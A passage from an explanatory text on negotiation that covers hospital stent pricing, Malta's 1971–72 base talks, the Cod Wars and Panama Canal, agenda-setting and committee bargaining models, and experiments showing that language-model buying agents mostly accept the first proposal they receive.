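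The main analysis covers 508 facilities that bought drug-eluting stents, small tubes that keep arteries open. Before they had access to the data, they paid $1,615 per stent on average, with a standard deviation of $164. Some of this variation reflected how much they bought. The 10% of hospitals that bought the most stents, about 188 a month, paid 7% less than the 10% that bought the fewest, about 7 a month. But prices also varied widely among hospitals of similar size that bought similar amounts.

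Grennan and Swanson use Rubinstein's model of alternating offers to explain how a buyer's ignorance could raise prices. The hospital makes the first offer without knowing how patient the supplier is. Suppose there is $100 of surplus to divide and the hospital has a discount factor of 0.9. It would have to leave about $66 to a patient supplier with a factor of 0.95, but only about $29 to an impatient one with a factor of 0.8. A hospital that thinks its supplier is probably patient offers $66, which an impatient supplier would also accept. If the hospital learns what the same supplier accepted elsewhere, it can offer less.

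New members supplied a year of purchase records from before they joined, so Grennan and Swanson could follow each hospital's prices before and after it gained access. They compared those changes with changes over the same period at hospitals that did not yet have access, a method called difference-in-differences that removes price trends common to all hospitals. Hospitals might still have joined just as they began to cut costs in other ways, but before they joined, their prices did not diverge significantly from those of the comparison hospitals.

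Averaged over all hospitals and brands, the effect was small and could have been zero. Where a hospital had been paying a high price for a brand, the price fell by an average of $27 per stent. Among these cases, it fell by $71, about 4% of the average stent price, where the hospital bought a lot of the brand, and by $17 where it bought less.

The pattern was broadly similar across 52 product types. Where hospitals had been paying high prices for large volumes, they saved 3.9% on products that doctors choose by brand, such as stents and artificial hips, and 1.6% on commodities such as gloves.

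These figures understate how much the information was worth in a negotiation, because they include hospitals that were still tied to old contracts. Access to the data made hospitals more likely to renegotiate and led to larger price cuts when they did. The members had also been paying slightly less than hospitals in a more representative sample, so others may have had more to gain.

The savings could also have come from purchasing staff working harder once their managers could see what other hospitals paid. Grennan and Swanson tested this with newly launched brands. Nobody can look up a new brand's price yet, but the staff know that their managers will soon be able to. If fear of that comparison were the main cause, members should have paid less from the start. They found weak evidence for this, and most of the savings seem to have come from learning about suppliers.

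Small buyers probably gained less because studying the data takes time. Under the model, a hospital will study the data only if the likely saving per unit, multiplied by the number of units, exceeds the cost of doing so. A hospital that buys seven stents a month may overpay for each one and still have little reason to investigate. Software that compares prices cheaply could therefore especially help small buyers, though it would not give them the purchasing volume of a large hospital.

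Consumers seem to benefit from price information too. Grennan and Swanson cite a 2006 study of car buyers by Florian Zettelmeyer, Fiona Scott Morton and Jorge Silva-Risso as evidence that buyers do better when they know how low a seller will go. The hospital results extend this to professional negotiators, even though one might expect them to know this already.

The study of 25 million eBay negotiations by Backus and colleagues examined experience and patience, and did not give anyone new price data. Experienced users captured more of the surplus. Part of their advantage may come from knowing what things sell for, but they may also bargain better, and comparing them with inexperienced users cannot separate the two. Bergemann and colleagues summarise the study as finding that sellers' offers fell and buyers' offers rose as talks went on. People also bargained differently over expensive and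 cheap items, because haggling takes effort whatever the price. This fits the hospital finding that information helps most when more money is at stake.

Bergemann and colleagues also describe work by Green and Plunkett (2022), who trained neural networks on past eBay transactions. The networks outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. A person who has looked up recent sale prices and has the time can use both tactics.

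Price data helped the hospitals because a given brand of stent is the same product everywhere. It would help the buyer in the company problem much less. Even if he knew similar companies had sold for $60 a share, he could not tell whether this one had found oil. He needs information about this company, or a price that depends on its value. If he offered to pay 1.25 times whatever the company proved to be worth to its owners, each side would gain at every possible value, by an average of $12.50 a share. That works only if both can trust the later valuation. A used-car buyer can get something similar by asking for a warranty on the gearbox, which costs the seller little if the gearbox is sound and a lot if she knows it is about to fail.

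## Small states negotiating with large ones

A small state can sometimes get much of what it wants from a state with a hundred times its population and an army it could never resist. Malta did in 1971 and 1972, when it renegotiated the rent for British military bases on the island. Malta's prime minister asked for far more than Britain would pay, and Britain's allies then made up part of the difference. *To the Highest Bidder*, a 1975 study by the political scientist Howard Wriggins, examines the dispute.

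### Malta's bases

Malta lies between Sicily and Libya and became independent of Britain in 1964. Britain kept its bases there under a ten-year agreement that cost it about £5 million a year. In June 1971 the Malta Labour Party won an election by a single seat, after its leader, Dom Mintoff, had promised to make the British "pay through the nose". He declared the agreement void and asked for a much higher rent.

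*Malta* (Cooper, 1980), a master's thesis that draws on Wriggins, reports that Mintoff first demanded £30 million a year and Britain offered £8.5 million. Mintoff also expelled NATO's naval commander in the Mediterranean, asked the American Sixth Fleet to stop visiting Maltese ports, and met the Soviet ambassador. The Press (1971) put his demand at about £18 million by the end of December.

| Date | Malta's position, per year | Offer to Malta, per year |
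|---|---|---|
| July–August 1971 | £30 million | £8.5 million |
| September 1971 | provisional acceptance | £9.5 million |
| December 1971 | £18 million | £9.5 million |
| January 1972 | £18 million | about £12 million |
| February 1972 | no answer yet | £14 million |
| 26 March 1972 | acceptance | £14 million |

The September figure came from a meeting between Mintoff and the British prime minister, Edward Heath. Britain paid £4.75 million in advance, which it took to be six months' rent, but Mintoff later said it covered only three. Over Christmas he demanded another £4.25 million to let British forces stay beyond 31 December, according to Hansard (1972), the record of debates in the British Parliament. Britain refused and began to withdraw. Mintoff, whom NATO diplomats came to call "Deadline Dom", moved his deadline to 15 January and then dropped it.

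Britain kept withdrawing its troops and set 31 March as its own date for leaving. According to Hansard, the defence secretary, Lord Carrington, described £14 million in February as NATO's final financial offer. Mintoff signed a seven-year agreement for that amount on 26 March, when only 30 of the garrison's usual 4,000 men remained. The agreement also kept the forces of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact out of the bases.

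### The high demand and the rival bidders

The £30 million demand raised the total offer by only £1 million over the summer. Hansard shows that Britain's share stayed at £5.25 million after September, so the rest of the increase came from its allies, whose share rose from £4.25 million to £8.75 million. Denis Healey, speaking for the opposition, congratulated Mintoff on nearly tripling the original sum and the British government on not raising its offer.

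The allies paid because they worried about who might use Malta's harbours next, though Britain worried less. The Shift News (2025) recalls a British source who was asked whether a Russian naval base in Malta would trouble him and replied, "Yes, but not $11 million worth." President Richard Nixon thought Britain risked losing Malta to the Soviets and proposed that NATO add to the British payments. The head of the US Navy, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, agreed that "we ought to pay a little more blackmail".

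Libya was the only rival bidder known to have paid anything. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave Malta £1.5 million and lent it the equivalent of the suspended British payments. A memo in the National Security Council's *White House Role in Malta Negotiations* (1971) describes Libyan cash as a reward for ousting NATO. The money let Mintoff hold out longer but could not replace the British presence. British forces were spending about £13 million a year on the island, and according to Hansard, about 6,100 Maltese would have lost their jobs in a full withdrawal.

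Malta had a poor alternative to a deal. In the alternating-offers model, an alternative that a negotiator would not take does not raise the price. Mintoff gained more by making a failure of the talks look worse for NATO, which raised the most its members would pay. This worked better on the Americans than on the British foreign secretary, who told Parliament he did not believe Mintoff wanted Soviet forces on the island.

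The high demand may still have affected how much of the allies' money Malta got. The final rent was very close to £13.75 million, the midpoint between December's figures of £18 million and £9.5 million. The startup negotiations that Kagan and colleagues ran also tended to end near a midpoint. But the midpoint between the opening positions was £19.25 million. NATO may have split the difference between the December figures, or it may have reached the most it would pay.

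Mintoff's other negotiations are a rough test of whether his demands worked on their own. In 1958, when Malta was still a colony, he asked Britain for £7.5 million in grants and £15 million in loans, among other things. Britain had just decided to cut its overseas garrisons and no other buyer was in sight, so it refused, and his government resigned. Cooper finds that the same style had stopped working by the summer of 1980, when Western governments no longer expected Malta to side with the Soviets. The three episodes differed in many other ways, but they suggest that his demands worked only when somebody feared the alternative.

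### Power on the issue at hand

*Power and tactics in international negotiation* (Habeeb, 1988) separates a state's total power from its power on a particular issue. Power on an issue depends on how good each side's alternatives are, how committed each is to the result it wants, and how far each can achieve it alone. A large state can be far ahead in total power and still be weak on one issue, which is why counting ships or soldiers would not have predicted the result in Malta.

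The Cod Wars, Iceland's fishing disputes with Britain, show this most clearly. Iceland had about 220,000 people in the 1970s and no armed forces beyond a small coast guard. It claimed exclusive fishing rights out to 12 nautical miles in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. British trawlers kept fishing inside the new limits, and the Royal Navy sent frigates to protect them. Icelandic patrol boats towed devices that cut the trawlers' nets. Frigates could ram the patrol boats, but they could not protect dozens of trawlers spread over a wide area well enough to make fishing practical.

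Fish made up about three-quarters of Iceland's exports, while in Britain the loss of Icelandic fishing grounds fell mainly on a few ports. Icelandic politicians also brought a second issue into the fishing dispute by threatening to close the American base at Keflavik, which tracked Soviet submarines. Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain in February 1976. That June, Britain accepted a limit of 24 trawlers a day for six months, after which its boats left.

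Changing international law may explain part of that result. Many states were moving towards 200-mile limits in the mid-1970s, and Britain adopted one at the start of 1977. Iceland might have got the same waters a few years later without cutting any trawlers' nets.

Panama needed longer to replace the 1903 treaty that gave the United States control of the canal and a strip of land around it. *The Panama Canal Negotiations*, by Habeeb and Zartman, covers the period from the riots of January 1964, which killed more than twenty people, to the signing of a new treaty in 1977. Panama could not have taken the canal by force. But the locks and dams were vulnerable to sabotage, and the United States would have found them difficult to run among a hostile population. Like Iceland with its patrol boats, Panama could make the existing arrangement worse for the other side.

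Panama had less control over the outcome than Iceland. Iceland could declare a fishing limit and start enforcing it the same day, but Panama needed the United States to hand over the canal. That may be one reason the canal talks took thirteen years and the handover another twenty-two.

### When a negotiator cannot concede

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator who cannot concede may do better than one who can. In one of his examples, a house buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will not pay more than a certain price.

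The same device would work in the used-car sale, where the buyer would pay up to $10,000 and the seller has a dealer's offer of $8,000. Suppose the buyer signs a contract to give a friend $3,000 if he pays more than $8,100 for the car. At a price of $9,000, he would gain $1,000 from the purchase but owe his friend $3,000, so he would rather walk away. The seller can now take $8,100 from him or $8,000 from the dealer. The buyer has secured $1,900 of the $2,000 surplus by giving up his freedom to pay more.

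The contract helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it before she makes a commitment of her own. She must also believe that the friend would collect the money. And the contract must be hard to undo, since otherwise she will tell the buyer to cancel it. Even a perfect commitment fails if the seller has bound herself in the same way to accept no less than $9,900. There is then no sale, although both wanted one.

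Mintoff's deadlines were visible, but he kept moving them, so they were poor commitments in Schelling's sense. They probably worked by making him look unpredictable. His allied counterparts could not be sure he would stop in time, and some preferred to pay. The British withdrawal was a better commitment because it was expensive to reverse. Britain flew out soldiers' families, moved its aircraft elsewhere and began to ship out its stores. After NATO called £14 million final, the annual rent did not rise again.

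Britain had also said repeatedly that it would not increase its own contribution. Britain kept that commitment partly because the allies could pay more, which left room for a deal without Britain backing down. A weak party that faces a public refusal can sometimes look for a similar way around it.

Domestic politics can also commit a leader to a position. Iceland's parliament voted unanimously for the 50-mile limit in 1972, and any prime minister who gave it up would have faced a furious public. The effect of Mintoff's one-seat majority was less clear. He could say that his voters would not forgive a low rent, but Heath expected the economic damage of a British withdrawal to bring Mintoff down first. A leader's weakness at home helps in a negotiation only if conceding would hurt him more than having no deal.

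A commitment cannot influence the other side if they don't know about it. After the US Senate approved the canal treaties, Panama's ruler, Omar Torrijos, announced that he would have had the canal attacked if the Senate had rejected them. His announcement came too late to influence the vote, but the general knowledge that the canal was hard to defend could have influenced it.

### Unequal negotiations compared

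Malta, Iceland and Panama are single cases, each with its own explanation. In their book *Power and Negotiation* (2000), the political scientist William Zartman and the psychologist Jeffrey Rubin look for a wider pattern and ask how weaker parties can negotiate with stronger ones "and still get something".

In earlier laboratory experiments, pairs with equal power reached agreement more often than unequal pairs, needed fewer rounds and made larger concessions, although equal pairs could also reach stalemate when both were competitive. Zartman and Rubin, however, concluded from cases of real states that negotiations between unequal states tended to be more efficient and effective than those between equals, because each side knew its role. The negotiations between equals in their book include the Korean War armistice talks, which took two years.

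Both findings could be right. Strangers in a laboratory have no shared history, and the weaker one may refuse a deal just to resist exploitation. States usually know each other and expect to deal again. Equally strong states may also each spend a long time proving that they will not back down. But an efficient negotiation can leave the weaker side with very little, so the comparative finding is better evidence of whether unequal states agree than of who gains.

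The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Scholars write about Malta in 1972 because the outcome was surprising. *Neutralism as a strategic culture for a small state* (Pirotta and Sammut, 2023) covers the case in a volume whose title refers to the successes of small states. Few chapters cover small states that asked for more money and got nothing. Even if bold demands failed nine times in ten, a collection of the successes would make them look effective. A fair estimate of how often they work would need a list of all such disputes, compiled without regard to outcome.

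Definitions can also make the theory too easy to confirm. Zartman notes in *Justice in Negotiation* that some cases of the weak doing well disappear if one changes the definition of power. If scholars decide after the event that the winner must have had more power on the issue, Habeeb's idea fits every result and so can't predict any. It is more useful when scholars can check the sources of that power in advance. In 1975, for example, one could already see how much Iceland depended on fish and how easily its boats could cut a net.

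### Keeping the other side to the deal

A small state that wins good terms still has to get them carried out. No court can reliably force a large state to pay rent it agreed to or keep its troops at home. If the large state can later ignore the deal with few consequences, the terms are worth little from the start.

In Malta's case, the larger side asked for reassurance. Hansard records that the MP Patrick Wall asked what would stop Mintoff from denouncing the new agreement as he had the old one. The minister could only answer that sovereign states keep their treaties. According to TIME's *MALTA*, Mintoff later refused a quarterly payment and demanded a higher rent, and the allies offered him a further $2 million.

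Iceland had also gone back on an agreement. In 1961 it had accepted that Britain could take any later extension of Iceland's fishing limits to the International Court of Justice, but when Britain did so in 1972, Iceland refused to take part. The court ruled in 1974 that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British boats. Iceland ignored the ruling, and British boats still could not fish undisturbed.

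A deal that the parties carry out in instalments can partly enforce itself. Suppose the bases are worth £20 million a year to a large state, which pays £14 million in rent at the end of each year. By refusing to pay once it saves £14 million, but the small state then closes the bases, and the large state loses a net gain of £6 million in every later year. If its discount factor is δ, those later gains are worth

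6δ / (1 − δ)

million pounds today. At a discount factor of 0.9 that comes to £54 million, so the large state pays. At 0.6 it comes to only £9 million, and the large state does better to default. A government that expects to lose the next election may count the future as cheaply as that.

The sum assumes that the deal has no fixed end. In the last year of a seven-year lease, the large state has no later gains to protect by making the final payment. Charging rent in advance solves this problem for the small state, but the large state must then trust that it will get what it paid for. The deal also enforces itself only if the small state can close the bases. If the large state could hold them by force, it could refuse to pay and still keep them.

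Panama faced that danger. The U.S. Senate attached a condition to the canal treaties, claiming a right to use military force if the canal closed. The United States invaded Panama in 1989 to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega, but still handed over the canal on schedule at the end of 1999. In January 2025 President Donald Trump said the United States would take the canal back. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a wider erosion of the norms that protect sovereignty and restrain the use of force. If large states face weaker consequences for breaking such norms, a small state should rely less on promises and more on terms it can enforce itself or collect on early.

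### Attention, politics and reputation

Some of the leverage in these cases came from how large states make decisions. Mintoff did all of Malta's bargaining himself, against several governments with different aims. The US State Department wanted to treat Malta as a European problem, but the White House kept overruling it. When Mintoff demanded quick cash in the summer of 1971, the State Department at first accepted the British view that he had no crisis. By the time Britain agreed to pay, he had taken money from Libya.

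A large state's inattention does not always help the small one. Mintoff first had to get Washington's attention, which he did by turning away its ships and expelling the NATO admiral. In July 1971 the White House ordered a full review of American policy, set out in the National Security Council's *Policy Toward Malta* (1971). The following January he wrote directly to Nixon to complain about Heath, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Malta to the Department of State*. By 1980, in Cooper's account, few governments except Libya's were listening to him.

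Politics inside the large state can help or hurt the small one. British ministers could give up distant fishing grounds because most voters did not depend on them. But many Americans saw the Panama Canal as their own. The Senate approved the two treaties by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than the required two-thirds, so Panama could not have pushed for much better terms without losing the deal.

Britain's concern for its reputation protected Iceland, because sinking the patrol boats of a much smaller NATO ally would have damaged Britain's standing everywhere else. The United States likewise had to consider its standing in Latin America. A government that cared about neither voters nor allies would have been much harder to win concessions from.

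Hard bargaining can also damage a small state's reputation. Mintoff gained £4.5 million a year, or £31.5 million over the seven-year agreement, by holding out after September 1971, but the same methods made later governments less willing to help. The White House's *U.S. Policy Toward Malta* (1986) ruled out special economic help as long as the Maltese government's "erratic behavior" threatened Western interests.

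Other leverage did not depend on the large state making a mistake or being embarrassed. NATO had a reason to pay Malta as long as the Soviets might really have used its harbours. Iceland would still have cut British trawlers' nets if the British government had had unlimited attention and no elections to face.

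## Who proposes, and in what order the issues come

Dom Mintoff used one part of agenda control, the deadline, when he set dates for British troops to leave Malta. A company that bargains through its own software can also control who proposes, which issues come up and in what order. Even a well-informed customer could do badly if the software shows a price that they can only accept or decline, leaves out the warranty, asks for a budget before it mentions delivery, and lets the offer lapse at midnight.

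### A budget that voters can only accept or refuse

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analyze how much the right to propose benefits whoever holds it, with local budgets in mind. In many American districts, a school board proposes next year's spending and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, such as last year's budget or zero. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer, whom they call the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible and knows exactly what the voters want.

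Suppose one voter decides the result. Her ideal budget is 50, and she judges any other budget only by its distance from 50. The fallback of 20 and a budget of 80 are both 30 away, so she is indifferent between them. Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes, so the setter asks for 80 and gets it. Only the setter can propose, so the voter cannot hold out for 50. If others could propose budgets too, someone would propose 50 and win.

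A worse fallback for the voter makes the setter stronger. If the voter's ideal is m and the fallback is a lower number q, the setter can get up to 2m − q.

| Fallback | Highest budget the voter accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 or more | the fallback itself |

The exact figures depend on the voter disliking both kinds of error equally. The general result requires only that each voter has one favourite budget and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction.

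Some of the consequences are odd. Residents may be better off if the school board can raise some tax without asking them, because that improves the fallback. Reviewing every government programme from a base of zero, a popular idea for saving money in the 1970s, could strengthen an agency that nobody wants to close. Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though the old bridge's condition has no bearing on how big the new one should be. If it is bad enough, they approve a plan even though every one of them would prefer a smaller one.

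Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where each school district's fallback depended by law on a tax base set in 1916. If they are right, districts with a small 1916 base should spend more today than similar districts with a large one. If rival proposals were possible, the fallback should make no difference.

When the other side can make a single final offer, each dollar of improvement in the responder's fallback, or outside option, gains the responder a full dollar, compared with fifty cents under the Nash split. In the used-car sale, if the buyer found another car for $9,000, the most that a seller with this power could charge would fall by $1,000. A second quote is therefore most valuable to a customer who cannot make counteroffers.

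The model covers only one vote, though. A voter who expects a better proposal next month has a reason to reject 80, and a customer who can come back tomorrow is in a similar position.

### What proposers get in the laboratory

The simplest experiment on the right to propose is the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept a penny, so theory predicts an offer close to zero. Tisserand's *Ultimatum game* pooled 97 results from 42 articles published between 1983 and 2012 and found that proposers offered 42.3% of the sum on average. Responders usually refuse about one offer in six, and they refuse less often when the sum is large.

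Proposers may be generous because they want to be fair or because they fear a refusal. When experimenters remove that fear by taking away the responder's right to refuse, people still give away about 28% on average. A rough comparison of averages from different experiments suggests that the right to refuse adds around 14 percentage points to the responder's share and that the proposer's sense of fairness provides the rest. A program instructed to maximise profit may have no sense of fairness, so a person facing one would depend more on being willing to refuse and on the program predicting this.

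With more than two people, the proposer can also leave somebody out. The political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of this in 1989. A committee of n members divides a sum. A random draw picks one member to propose a division, which needs q votes to pass. If it fails, the committee draws again, and the sum loses part of its value. As before, δ is the fraction that remains.

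After a failed vote, every member has the same chance of proposing next, so each expects an average share of 1/n, worth δ/n after the delay. A member will therefore vote for any proposal that gives him at least δ/n. The proposer buys the q − 1 votes she needs at that price and keeps the rest:

1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

In a committee of five with majority rule, where members lose nothing by waiting, the proposer keeps 60%, gives two members 20% each and gives the other two nothing. If the vote has to be unanimous, she must give the other four members 20% each and keeps only 20% herself. Most of her power comes from being able to choose which members to include in the deal.

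*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (Agranov, 2020) surveys the laboratory tests. In the first test of this version of the game, Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer used committees of five. Proposers took more than anyone else but much less than the model predicts, even after playing many times. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) collects the data from every majority-rule experiment of this kind through 2018. As the model predicts, most committees agree without delay, and the proposer usually offers a share to only as many members as she needs for a majority. But her own share does not match the prediction, and when Baranski and Morton estimated it directly in a 2020 version of the study, they found "little support for the theory".

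Responders seem to behave much as the model predicts. In one experiment that Agranov describes, about 90% of votes fitted the rule of accepting any offer worth at least as much as continuing to bargain. So proposers may often be offering more than they need to. But they have some reason for caution. Baranski and Morton also found that committee members retaliate against a proposer whose plan has failed, and against those who supported it, so a greedy proposal risks more than one lost round.

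Other rules change the proposer's share. When a randomly chosen member could amend the proposal before the vote, proposers got less, but agreement took longer. In committees of three, a member with a veto got more than the others, and the veto mattered more than the right to propose.

In five-member committees that decided by majority rule, private messages before the proposal significantly raised the proposer's share. The other members competed for a place in the deal by telling her how little they would accept, and she picked the two who asked for the least. When every member had to agree, people mostly talked in public, often about fairness, and the divisions became more equal. A company whose software bargains with twenty suppliers in twenty separate chats is in the same position as the majority-rule proposer. The suppliers would do better if they could see one another's messages, although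 competition law may forbid them to coordinate.

A party with few votes can still have substantial bargaining power. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, used committees of three voting blocks in which no block had a majority. If the blocks hold 45, 45 and 9 votes, any two of them can pass a proposal, so the smallest is as useful a partner as either of the others. The Baron–Ferejohn model therefore predicts equal power for all three, while Gamson's law predicts shares in proportion to votes. Agranov reports that the Baron–Ferejohn model fitted the results better, though not perfectly.

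### Trading issues instead of splitting them

The right to propose matters less when both sides can gain from a trade. Suppose an employer and a job candidate still have to settle her start date and how much she works from home. The employer values getting its way on the start date at 8 and on working from home at 2, while the candidate values getting her way on them at 2 and 8.

If they split each issue evenly, each gets 4 + 1 = 5. If the employer chooses the start date and the candidate works from home, each gets 8. The trade raises the total from 10 to 16.

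Taking the issues one at a time can prevent that trade. Suppose the parties settle the start date first and can't reopen it. If the candidate gives way on the date, she has nothing left to offer when they reach the place of work. The employer can then insist on splitting that issue, which leaves the employer with 8 + 1 = 9 and her with 4. She expects this, so she holds out for half on the start date, and both end up with 5. The simplest remedy is to agree beforehand that nothing is final until they have settled everything.

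Splitting can also prevent a deal that both sides want. If the candidate has another job worth 6 to her, she turns down an offer worth 5 and leaves, although a package worth 8 to each side was available.

An employer that controls the choice of issues could declare that office work is company policy and negotiate only about the start date. If the two sides then split the date evenly, the employer would get 4 + 2 = 6 and the candidate 1. The employer would get its way on office work but end up with 2 less than in the trade. A fixed policy is better for the employer only if it can also get most of what it wants on the start date. A candidate who meets a fixed policy can therefore truthfully point out what the employer would gain by making an exception.

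The right to propose is still an advantage when the issues are bundled into a package. Suppose the candidate's other job is worth 5 to her and the employer can make one final offer. The employer gives her five-eighths of what she wants on working from home and keeps the rest. It gets 8.75 and she gets 5, the same as she would have had by leaving.

A negotiator may also be able to choose which issue comes up. Chen models this for a governing party that can take up one issue at a time, such as immigration or health care. A strong party sets the policy alone, while a weak one has to leave the opposition at least as well off as before. By Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning, a weak governing party should look for the issue on which the opposition most dislikes the present situation. Likewise, a tenant with little leverage over the rent could start with a broken boiler that the landlord also wants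 replaced.

In one experiment in Agranov's survey, committees of three chose a policy on which each member had a different ideal point. Some committees could divide a sum of money at the same time. These committees passed first proposals much more often, and their members were generally better off in total. The agreed policy also moved away from the middle member's ideal, as theory predicted, because the two members at the extremes could strike a deal without him. Adding an issue can therefore leave a particular member of a group worse off even though it raises the total.

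### Several offers at once, and late offers

To find a trade, each side has to learn what the other cares about, but revealing a priority can put a side at a disadvantage. One way around this is to offer several packages at once. Program on Negotiation's *The Negotiator's Dilemma* recommends offering two or more that are worth the same to the person making the offer.

The job candidate could let the employer choose between two offers. In the first, the employer sets the start date and she works entirely from home, which is worth 8 to her. In the second, she sets the start date and works from home three-quarters of the time, which is worth 2 + 6 = 8, so she doesn't mind which the employer picks. The first offer is worth 8 to the employer and the second only 0.5, so she can infer from its choice that it cares about the date.

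Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma*, ran six experiments that compared offering several equivalent packages at once with offering a single package. Offering several improved both the economic results and the relationship between the parties. Because the comparison group also offered a package, the experiments do not measure what people lose by negotiating one issue at a time.

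The candidate's two packages reveal how much of one thing she would trade for another, though not the worst deal she would accept. If the employer was already happy for her to work from home, she could lose out, as Loschelder's MBA students did when they revealed a shared preference. Asking the employer a few questions before offering the packages would reduce this risk.

Those questions take time, which is a reason to make the first offer late. *Good things come to those who wait* (Sinaceur et al., 2013) compared early and late first offers. In its first experiment, late offers led to more creative agreements that better served both parties' underlying interests. The paper contrasts this with the usual finding that whoever makes the first offer gets a larger share.

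The two findings are compatible. If price is the only issue, there is no trade between issues to discover, and a candidate who knows the market loses little by naming a number early. If there are several issues, she can discuss them first and still make the first offer. She can't do this if an online form requires a salary figure on its first page.

### Who has the last word before a deadline

A firm deadline can turn an ordinary negotiation into an ultimatum game, because whoever receives the last offer must accept it or get nothing. Suppose two people divide $100 by alternating offers, and each round of delay destroys 10% of the remaining value. With two rounds, the second proposer could demand all of the $90 left at the end, so the first proposer has to offer $90 at the start and keeps $10. With three rounds, the first proposer also makes the last offer, and the same reasoning gives her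 $91.

Adding one round moves $81 from one side to the other. The effect shrinks as the talks get longer, but even with ten rounds the side that makes the last offer should get about $66. Rubinstein's model avoids this by having no final round. The last offer is probably worth much less in practice, because real proposers in the ultimatum game get far less than theory predicts. Still, a customer who learns that a chat will close after his next message should notice who gets to make the last offer.

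The deadline also has to be real, unlike the ones that Mintoff kept moving. An uncertain deadline can end the talks before the parties agree. In an experiment by Anna Merkel and Christoph Vanberg, which Agranov describes, every second of conversation raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Committees that needed unanimity talked longer and broke down more often, especially when some members had better fallbacks than others.

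### Buying agents that take the first proposal

When software does the buying, the order in which offers arrive may matter more than their content. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which language models shopped for customers and other models represented restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The buying agent could search for businesses, send them messages and pay. Only the businesses could send formal proposals, so the buyer's main decision was whether to accept one or wait for more.

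Each market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. The researchers instructed the buying agents to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

According to *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the research, AI buyers mostly bought from whichever seller answered first. The first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, while the third rarely won.

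| Buying agent | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

A sixth model, Qwen3-14B, chose nothing, probably because it often failed to complete a payment. GPT-5 took part in other experiments but does not appear in these figures.

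Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of answering first as 10- to 30-fold, but it was smaller in some cases. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. All the rates in the table are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 purchases. Answering first clearly helps, but the exact ratios are unreliable, since a 14-to-1 split could easily have been 13 to 2.

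It is also unclear how much this habit harmed the customers. In a companion test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of the search results, the three businesses were identical. If the three proposals were equally alike, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first. Another experiment gives better reason for concern, because customers did worse with every model when the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. The total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early proposals from them.

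No direct replication of the test seems to have appeared, but two later studies looked at the order of options on a page. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, each in both orders. Five small or older models took the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23 did not show this strong preference for the first position. The more capable ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose consistently by price and quality, but some weaker ones were almost indifferent between the hotels, and two barely responded to price.

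Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had models choose between two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines that differed only in a marketing sentence. GPT-4o picked the first-listed product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the sentence had little influence. They also raised the price of the first product until the models stopped preferring it. For models that responded to price, being listed first offset a price increase of at most 3.2%. The figure was 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two models that barely responded to price.

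GPT-4o had only a mild preference for the first item on a page, but it always accepted the first proposal to arrive. The more capable models seem able to compare offers they can see side by side, but in Magentic Marketplace they often bought before they had a second offer to compare. If they can compare offers this way, a marketplace could remove much of the advantage of proposing first by holding all proposals until a set time and delivering them together. A customer could also tell the agent to collect three quotes before paying.

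Training may also help. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent that faced three buyers whose opening bids were between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent bargained only with the buyer who opened at $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never found out that another buyer had a budget of $40.11. After training, it quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three before choosing one.

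Until buying agents wait for more offers, sellers who reply quickly will have an advantage unrelated to their outside options or skill. A plumber who answers messages in the evening may lose a job to a firm whose software answered within a second, even if the plumber would have charged less. Setting prices for standard jobs in advance and sending complete quotes automatically could help the plumber.

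All the participants in these markets were programs, and Bansal and colleagues left markets that mix people and AI agents to future work. An experiment in which students exchanged alternating offers with GPT-5.4 tested the proposal right between a person and a machine. To measure the separate effect of controlling the issues, an experimenter would have to choose at random whether the person or the model decides which terms they discuss and in what order. Zhu and colleagues did not do this with their seven-term job offer, since the students and GPT-5 could discuss any of the terms freely. Their students' good result is therefore weak evidence of how people would do if a company's software decided which terms were open to discussion.

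## Students bargaining with GPT-5.4 in alternating offers

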